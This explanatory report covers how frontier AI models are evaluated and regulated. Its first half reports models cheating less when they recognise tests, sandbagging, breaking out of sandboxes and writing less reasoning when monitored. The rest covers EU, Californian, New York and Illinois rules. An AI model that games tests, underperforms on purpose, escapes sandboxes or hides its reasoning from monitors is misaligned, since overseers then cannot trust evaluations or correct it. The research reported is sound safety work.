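The results for Opus 4.6 were similar. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, which reports that weakening one pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The resulting rate was higher than those of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but lower than that of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had not altered those three models, so the comparison puts Opus 4.6 at a disadvantage. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

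A simpler experiment is to tell the model about the test. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an artificial task with an obvious chance to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the task came with one added line stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

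Fable 5.2 also cheated about 10% of the time across peralice's wider set of traps, compared with roughly 30% for the next best model. But it did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. peralice concluded that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the big change is in how it treats recognisable traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the conclusion holds up, a developer that relied on obvious traps would greatly overestimate how much the model had improved.

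#### When models do worse in tests

Models can behave worse in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

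The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in an evaluation, it made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

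This may also help explain peralice's result, because the added line named what the benchmark measured. The OpenAI comparison is also limited, because it matched test and real situations only approximately and covered a small sample of six models from one company. It is still good evidence that awareness can bias a score in either direction, and that a model that fails a test isn't always unsafe.

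#### A disputed improvement

The November system card for Mythos 5.2 shows that good results have become hard to interpret. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

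Better training and better recognition of tests would both produce such a drop. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed in October over which explained why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in a re-examination of an earlier incident. Because both would produce the same score, rerunning the test can't settle the disagreement, but an experiment that changes what the model believes about the test might.

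### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is a test that a model can't tell apart from real work. Kumari reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. OpenAI's simulated deployment starts from real conversations, which removes many of the signs of an invented scenario.

OpenAI warned in December that a model may still recognise a test when the simulated replies of its tools contradict one another, according to Infobae. The company found that models' awareness of being tested rises with each generation, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to keep working on realism and recheck a test that worked last year before reusing it.

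In a 2026 study of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked. The scenarios may still be better than older ones, because models may not consider whether they are being tested unless prompted.

Testers can also set aside the runs in which a model mentions a test. For a set of case studies in 2026, Anthropic picked transcripts without such remarks, but cautioned that this was far from enough to settle the question. The method also becomes weaker as models voice their suspicions less often. Weakening the internal signs of suspicion can work even when a model never voices it, but researchers may miss some of those signs. This approach also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without such access, governments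 and independent evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control.

### Detecting sandbagging

Researchers studying detection need models that they know are sandbagging, so they make their own. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, while the rest were harmless decoys. A second team then tried to identify the sandbagging models.

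The second team could not do so reliably. Further training was the most useful method. After training on even a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently showed their full ability. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

That drawback matters less for a capability threshold. A developer that wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon can use the higher score, whatever the reason for the rise. Proof of sandbagging matters more in arguments about trustworthiness, because underperforming on purpose would itself be alarming. The sandbagging in the game was also artificial, and a model that had started sandbagging by itself might respond differently to training.

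Reading a model's written reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, is another way to look for sandbagging, but it is becoming less reliable as models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes.

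### Discounting the results

Evaluators disagree about how much to trust a test when the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo took the strictest position, in its testing of early versions of Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, Apollo observed so much evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo therefore treated a pass as close to the bottom row of the table in the example above.

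In its March review of Anthropic's report on the same model, METR (2026) pointed to minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and thought there might be more. It recommended deeper investigation but did not quantify how much evaluation awareness had weakened the assessment as evidence.

Anthropic relies on several kinds of evidence, as it did in its August report. For Mythos 5.2, this evidence included monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings. Transcripts of internal use are the most helpful check on evaluation awareness because they record actual work. Outside testing is less helpful because a model that recognises Anthropic's tests can probably recognise outside tests too.

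*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic updates its safety argument with each release by listing what has changed. Anthropic has no rule for deciding when such changes undermine the argument. For Mythos 5.2, it acknowledged stronger covert capabilities and weaker support for two of its main claims about unknown misalignment, but decided that its conclusions still had enough support. thezvi mostly agrees, but worries that a series of small changes, each judged tolerable, could leave the argument no longer believable.

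A rule would be hard to write because the rate of suspicion alone doesn't determine how much to discount a pass. In the earlier example, suppose an unsafe model considered the possibility of a test 96% of the time, the figure for Mythos 5.2. If it passed 95% of the time when it considered this and 20% of the time when it didn't, it would pass about 92% of the time overall. The chance of danger after a pass would then be 9.4%, and the test would be almost worthless. If it passed 20% of the time either way, the chance would be 2.2%, and the test would be useful.

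Evaluators have good reason to trust a pass less when a model may have recognised the test, but at present they mostly choose the size of the discount by judgement. OpenAI's results suggest that some tests need a correction in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. This would help readers identify the weakest tests, but not correct the scores. Correcting them requires an estimate of how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested, which the experiments on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 begin to provide. A cautious developer could report the model's behaviour with and without that suspicion, and base the safety case on the worse of the two.

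OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between how its models behave in tests and in real use. This is the most convincing correction because it replaces a guess about the model's beliefs with a record of what it did, but most of that record arrives after the release decision. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for keeping tests before release but shifting to gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation as the main means of control. Monitoring can have the same problem as testing, though. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching.

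## Laws that require developers to evaluate their most capable models

Developers ran most of the tests described above voluntarily and chose how to respond to the results. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require developers to publish their methods and findings. None of these laws sets a score that a model must stay below before release. They require developers to test their models and explain their decisions, but largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

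### Which models the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that used less computing.

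A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which will often be before training ends. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model lacks such advanced capabilities. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying; otherwise they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. Test results are the natural evidence for this argument, so a developer could use low scores to avoid the testing rules and would have little reason to elicit the model's full ability first.

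The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement included in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) puts the number of such models at about 33 in July 2025. This figure can't be compared directly with the 5 to 15 companies, because one company can have several models above the threshold, but the number of models is clearly growing. The Act obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

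Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt it from these duties, although it can exempt less advanced models from some of the Act's other rules. A model can also count as "placed on the market" without a public launch. The Commission interprets the term to include models that a company uses internally for processes that are essential to a service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. It is less clear whether a model used only for the company's own research counts.

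### From a list of risks to a release decision

Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four duties. They must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The Act doesn't define a state-of-the-art evaluation. The Commission therefore had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the four duties.

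A signatory first needs a framework, similar to the frontier safety frameworks that companies had already published. It must specify when during development the company will run quick tests, for instance after a given amount of training. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will build a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. The company must then carry out a full assessment before release.

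**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must then look for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

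To analyse the risks, the company gathers outside information, such as incident records and expert interviews, runs its evaluations, and models how each scenario might unfold. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate may be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. This goes further than some companies' own policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Because both companies signed the Code, the frameworks they give to European officials must include tiers for both risks.

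When the company checks whether a model is below a tier, it has to add a safety margin to allow for improvements after the test, poor elicitation, and safeguards that users get around. The chapter gives no figure for the margin, so one company could defend a fourfold margin as "appropriate" while another insisted on fifteenfold.

The company may develop the model further, release it or use it only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the only part of the Code that lets a test result stop a release, and the company itself sets the criteria and judges whether they are met.

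### What the Code asks of an evaluation

The chapter requires the tests in a full assessment to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A test is internally valid if its results are accurate within the test setting, which requires, for example, enough samples and no test questions in the training data. It is externally valid if its results are a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and reproducible if others could repeat it and get a consistent answer.

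When eliciting the model's capabilities, testers must at least match the skill and tools of the attackers in the company's scenarios, and must test the model with the kind of software customers are likely to connect to it. They must also use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the model deceives them, including by sandbagging. If the release decision depends on particular safeguards, the company must also test how well they withstand attacks.

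These standards are close to what a careful evaluator would choose, but detecting sandbagging and correcting for evaluation awareness are still unsolved problems. A company that uses the best available method meets the requirement even if that method isn't good enough. The safety margin is supposed to cover the remaining error, but the company again has to judge how large that error might be.

The chapter is more specific about resources. It says evaluators need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to run and repeat long tests and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity and written reasoning. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. That would be more than enough time for an automated quiz but far too little for a laboratory trial with novices.

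### Outside evaluators, and when a company can do without them

With two exceptions, signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model before release. An evaluator is not independent if it depends on the company financially or operationally, or if the company can control its conclusions.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full assessment, and the company must know it well. The new model must not score higher than the reference on benchmarks of general or dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. Companies release new flagship models because they are more capable, so most would fail the benchmark condition. The exception mainly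 helps with smaller and cheaper models.

The second exception could cover any model. A company may go without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then count the missing review as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. How often companies can use this exception depends on what "qualified" means, which was still unsettled a year after the Code appeared. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to a workshop to help develop requirements for the evaluators' independence and qualifications.

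After releasing a model, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarity exception applies. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluations can catch mistakes, but only once people are already using the model.

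### The report to the AI Office

The company must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time its model goes on sale. The report is the nearest thing in European law to a safety case for a frontier model. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the margins used, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This list is valuable because it commits the company in writing to what would change its conclusion.

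The report must contain all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, a description of how testers elicited the model's capabilities, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five is very few, because if one run in ten had a problem, such as a refusal that lowered the score, five random runs would all miss it 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and will probably need to.

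The company may remove from the report only what national security law requires. It must update the report when something undermines the justification, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the company must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market.

The company must submit the report, but it does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead, so officials may see the test results three weeks after the model's release.

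The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, with sensitive material removed. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this for limiting outside scrutiny of the companies' practices. The criticism seems right. Some evaluation details would help an attacker, but companies can remove those and still publish a summary, which should rarely be dangerous in itself.

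### No certificate and no presumption of conformity

A company that completes these steps receives no certificate. The Act's rules on conformity assessment are in its chapter on high-risk AI systems, while general-purpose models are covered in a separate chapter. European Commission guidance says that a model is a component and becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A firm that builds recruitment software on a general-purpose model may therefore need a conformity assessment for the software, even though the model never had one.

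Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code confirms that they may do so for Article 55 as well. Following the Code does not give them a "presumption of conformity", the legal assumption that whoever follows a recognised standard meets the requirements it covers, although CSET described the benefit that way. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write, and PYMNTS quotes Commission guidelines as saying that signing the Code does not create a "presumption of conformity with the AI Act".

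Under a presumption of conformity, the Commission would have to show that a company had fallen short. The Code instead gives the company an accepted way to make its own case, but the company has to show that it did what the Code requires, not just that it signed.

Signing still has practical advantages. For companies that adhere to the Code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on checking their adherence. Other companies have to show that their methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission also has to take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it then loses these advantages and still has to meet its duties under the Act.

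The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list doesn't include Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, or the leading Chinese developers.

### What the Commission can do if a company falls short

The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but it still describes informal talks with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, as its first choice. It reserves its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

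The European Commission can start by demanding documents. It can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, under *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, can give officials access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. They may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would record their tests, so that it doesn't learn what they looked for. When choosing outside experts, the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with the company, or with other developers, over at least the previous 12 months.

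If such an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask for safeguards. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documents, copyright and representatives in the EU, but oddly not with Article 55. If a company tested its model badly, the Commission would therefore have to respond in another way, such as evaluating the model, restricting it or fining the company.

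The Commission's strongest power is to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and a first look suggests that the company has broken the Act. A pre-deployment result could trigger such an order, but officials would need to know about it in time, and the Model Report is ordinarily not due until the day of release.

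The European Commission can fine developers for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The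 other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In December, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, the Commission was reportedly planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, but told Bloomberg that it had so far sent only information requests.

Officials need enough people with the right skills to use these powers well. In 2025 the drafting chairs called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit alone. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the whole office was gaining 38 people as enforcement began. Staff must read reports from companies with far more evaluators and judge whether a test that found nothing was a good test.

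### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also covers a narrower range of risks, limited to single incidents in which weapons assistance, autonomous crimes such as cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't cover mass manipulation, one of the four risks that developers must assess in Europe.

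SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, assesses models against them, and uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't prescribe any test. By the time the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may leave out trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

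The public is therefore legally entitled to read more in California than in Europe, but European officials can see far more than Californian ones. Neither kind of access can replace the other, because the public can't check a summary against the full results, and officials with the full results can't rely on outside specialists to spot what they missed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a revenue threshold and publication duties similar to those in California's SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the Act close to SB 53.

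| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public must get | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, and a summary of results with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
| What officials must get | A nearly unredacted report on each model, from those who follow the Code | Incident reports and summaries about internal use | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
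| Whether a test result can block release | Yes, by the developer's own criteria; the Commission can also step in | Only if the developer's framework makes it do so | Only if the developer's framework makes it do so |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The American fines are small for the companies they apply to. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, and would hardly deter it from a profitable release. The greater deterrent is probably a public finding that the company broke its own safety policy or made a materially false statement about the risk from its models, which SB 53 also forbids.

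Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the same general approach and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find problems that no published summary would show, such as a test the company skipped or weapons filters it left off. But an annual audit can't hold up a release as a review before each release could. A developer that releases several models a year would get the auditor's view of most of them months after release.

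### Bars that developers set themselves

All these laws mostly hold developers to standards they wrote themselves, so a company with very loose risk tiers can still comply. CSET accepts that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk under the Code, but thinks it matters that they must choose it in advance, because they then can't loosen it when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous.

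The Code prevents this less firmly than CSET suggests. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release, and it may have early test results by then. It can also revise the framework later, provided it gives a reason, includes a changelog and gets the revision to the AI Office within five business days. A company may well be able to change its standards, then, but not unnoticed.

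Enforcing the standards that companies set for themselves also gives them an incentive to write vaguer commitments. When a framework was only a promise, a company risked little by publishing a firm commitment to pause, and doing so improved its reputation. Under SB 53, breaking that commitment is a violation, while a promise to "strongly consider" pausing is almost impossible to violate. Anthropic gave other reasons for softening its policy in February 2026, and there is no need to doubt them, but any company's lawyers would still recommend the softer wording.

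Prović, who works at the AI Office, replies that rules for a technology that changes this quickly go out of date if they are too specific, and leave companies unsure what to do if they are too vague. The Act is deliberately broad, Prović says, and the Code supplies detail that would have taken the European standards bodies years to write.

Experience with fixed numbers so far supports this. Within about a year of the Act entering into force, its computing threshold covered more models than the Code's drafters wanted. If lawmakers had set a maximum score on a biology quiz in 2023, nearly all of today's leading models would exceed it, and the law would have to ban them or be ignored. Companies would also have trained their models to do badly on that quiz. Even the Code may become outdated quickly. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, and at METR's November rate, the length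 of task that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

This is a reason not to fix the test in law, but a law can set a goal instead, as regulators in the older safety-case industries do. New York's deleted ban took a similar approach. Its standard of "unreasonable risk" can't become obsolete as a benchmark can, but a company would have had to guess what a court would later consider unreasonable, with no earlier cases to go by.

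A numerical limit on risk would be clearer, but a company could easily meet it without reducing the risk. Any risk estimate depends on guesses that no test can check, such as the number of would-be attackers, and the company could choose low ones to stay under the limit. Discretion would move from the legal standard to the estimate, where outsiders would find it harder to see.

The Code already allows the most promising compromise, in which the AI Office sets a minimum for companies without writing a fixed test into law. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate" and methods to be at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond what companies accept as best practice. The AI Office receives every signatory's framework in full, so it can see which company has the loosest tier for biological weapons and ask why. It can also issue guidance on what it will accept, and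 change that guidance much faster than the EU can amend the Act. The drafting chairs wanted the office to publish such guidance continually, but warned that its staff had so many urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow the frontier of AI development.

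## Conformity assessment and technical standards for high-risk AI systems

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will require a company that builds a general-purpose model into software for ranking job applicants to put the software through a conformity assessment, although the model doesn't need one. Test results are part of the evidence. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the company that runs the tests also chooses the pass mark.

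### How European product law works

European product law sets goals and leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies. Under the law on toys, for example, a toy for small children must not choke them. The matching standard describes a test cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, and a toy for children under three fails if a loose part fits inside. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard, but if the EU has officially referenced it, those who follow it gain a presumption of conformity.

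The manufacturer also has to carry out a conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) describes eight basic procedures that EU laws draw on. In the lightest, the manufacturer does all the checking. In others, it must hire a notified body, which is an outside organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved for the work. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product is lawful, and no outsider has checked many of the products that carry it.

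The AI Act applies this scheme to two groups of AI systems. The first is systems that are products such as medical devices, or safety components of products such as lifts, if existing law already requires an outside assessment. The second is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. When the European Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

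Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, think the AI Act's rule for products misses some dangerous systems. Medical software made to order for one patient can inform life-or-death decisions, but the rule doesn't class most of it as high-risk, because medical device law doesn't require an outside assessment for most custom-made devices. The older product laws sorted products by the dangers they posed without AI, and adding AI can make a product riskier without moving it into a higher class.

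### What the tests have to show

*Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk AI system's provider (the company that sells it under its own name) to test it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider must therefore decide what to measure and what counts as a pass before it sees the results. The thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose. They are presumably "probabilistic" because an AI system will make some errors, and the provider has to decide how many are tolerable.

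Testing is part of a wider process in which the provider identifies and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who makes that judgement or how much risk is too much. In practice the provider decides, unless a notified body or an authority later disagrees.

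Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Customers can use these figures to compare products only if the providers measured the same thing on similar data. The European Commission is supposed to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods.

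Robustness is harder to define than accuracy. A recruitment tool might have to cope with an unusual CV layout, an applicant who hides instructions to the software in white text, or a job market that has changed since training. Each needs a different test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found a mismatch between the law's terms and those used in machine-learning research, and wrote their analysis partly to help the people drafting standards. Until those standards exist, two careful companies could run quite different tests to comply with Article 15.

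### Who carries out the assessment

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act sets the conformity assessment procedure according to the kind of system. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended the part on regulated products.

| Kind of system | Example | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied standards covering the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
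| The other seven areas in Annex III | Ranking job applicants | The provider |
| Regulated products | A medical device with an AI component | Whoever the law on that product names |

Under the procedure called internal control, the provider itself checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical documentation shows compliance, and that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. No outsider has to see any of this before the system goes on sale.

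When a notified body is involved, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and continues to audit the provider after approval, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out. It can ask for more evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable ones itself. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system for face recognition, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

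Unlike lifts, software that decides who gets a job needs no outside check, partly because few organisations yet know how to assess such software. The Act lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough staff.

### A recruitment system from test plan to declaration

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads applications and marks each applicant as suitable or unsuitable for interview. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) breaks conformity assessment into questions, such as whether the provider has a risk management system and whether its data were high quality.

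The company identifies two main risks. The software could reject suitable applicants, and it could reject suitable women more often than suitable men. The company collects 2,000 past applications, half of them from suitable applicants, that experienced recruiters have reviewed again. Before testing, it writes down two thresholds. The software must agree with the recruiters at least 85% of the time, and the rates at which it rejects suitable women and suitable men must differ by no more than five percentage points.

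The software agrees with the recruiters in 88% of cases. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between 86.6% and 89.4%, so the software passes. It wrongly rejects 60 of the 500 suitable women (12%) and 45 of the 500 suitable men (9%). This gap of three percentage points is within the limit, but the 95% range for the true gap runs from slightly below zero to almost seven points.

Whether the software has passed depends on how the company wrote the second threshold. If the limit applies to the measured gap, the software has passed. If the company must be confident that the true gap is below five points, the software hasn't passed, and the company would need about 1,800 suitable women and 1,800 suitable men to show this at the same error rates. The second version seems closer to what "probabilistic" should mean, but Article 9 doesn't specify which to use.

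The choice of metric matters as much as the number. The test counts the recruiters' opinions as correct, so if the recruiters undervalued women, software that copied them perfectly would score 100% and show no gap. The company could instead measure how well the people it selected later performed in the job, but it would have no such data on people nobody hired.

The company's technical documentation includes the thresholds, the results and signed test reports. It also describes the data, the remaining risks and how human recruiters can overrule the software. Employment is one of the areas where internal control applies, so the company checks the documentation itself. It then signs the declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, registers the system in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

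The company chose the metrics, the test data, the pass mark and the degree of confidence, and then judged whether it had passed. Developers apply their own capability thresholds in a similar way, but here the company has made a legally binding statement, and an authority can demand the file, dispute the pass mark and take the product off the market. If a notified body assessed a face recognition system, the provider would still propose the pass mark, but that body could reject it before the system was sold.

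### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the company above replaced the language model inside its software with a different one, its old test results would be weak evidence of how the new version performs, and it would probably need a new assessment. Selling the same software for deciding which employees to promote would change the intended purpose.

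When a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider described in its original documentation don't count as a substantial modification. The recruitment company could, for instance, plan to retrain the software every month and commit to withdrawing any version that fell below its thresholds. This is sensible, since a full assessment every month would be impractical. But a provider could also describe the planned changes so broadly that they covered almost any update, and under internal control nobody else would read that description before sale.

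### Standards and deadlines in December 2026

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to the uses in Annex III on 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Neither the standards nor many of the national authorities were ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

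The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products that the Act covers directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a system qualifies if the provider lawfully sold or put into service one unit of the same type and model before the deadline. A company could therefore launch its recruitment software in November 2027 and continue to sell that version for years without an assessment. Most software companies update their products too often to benefit for long, but the rule gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

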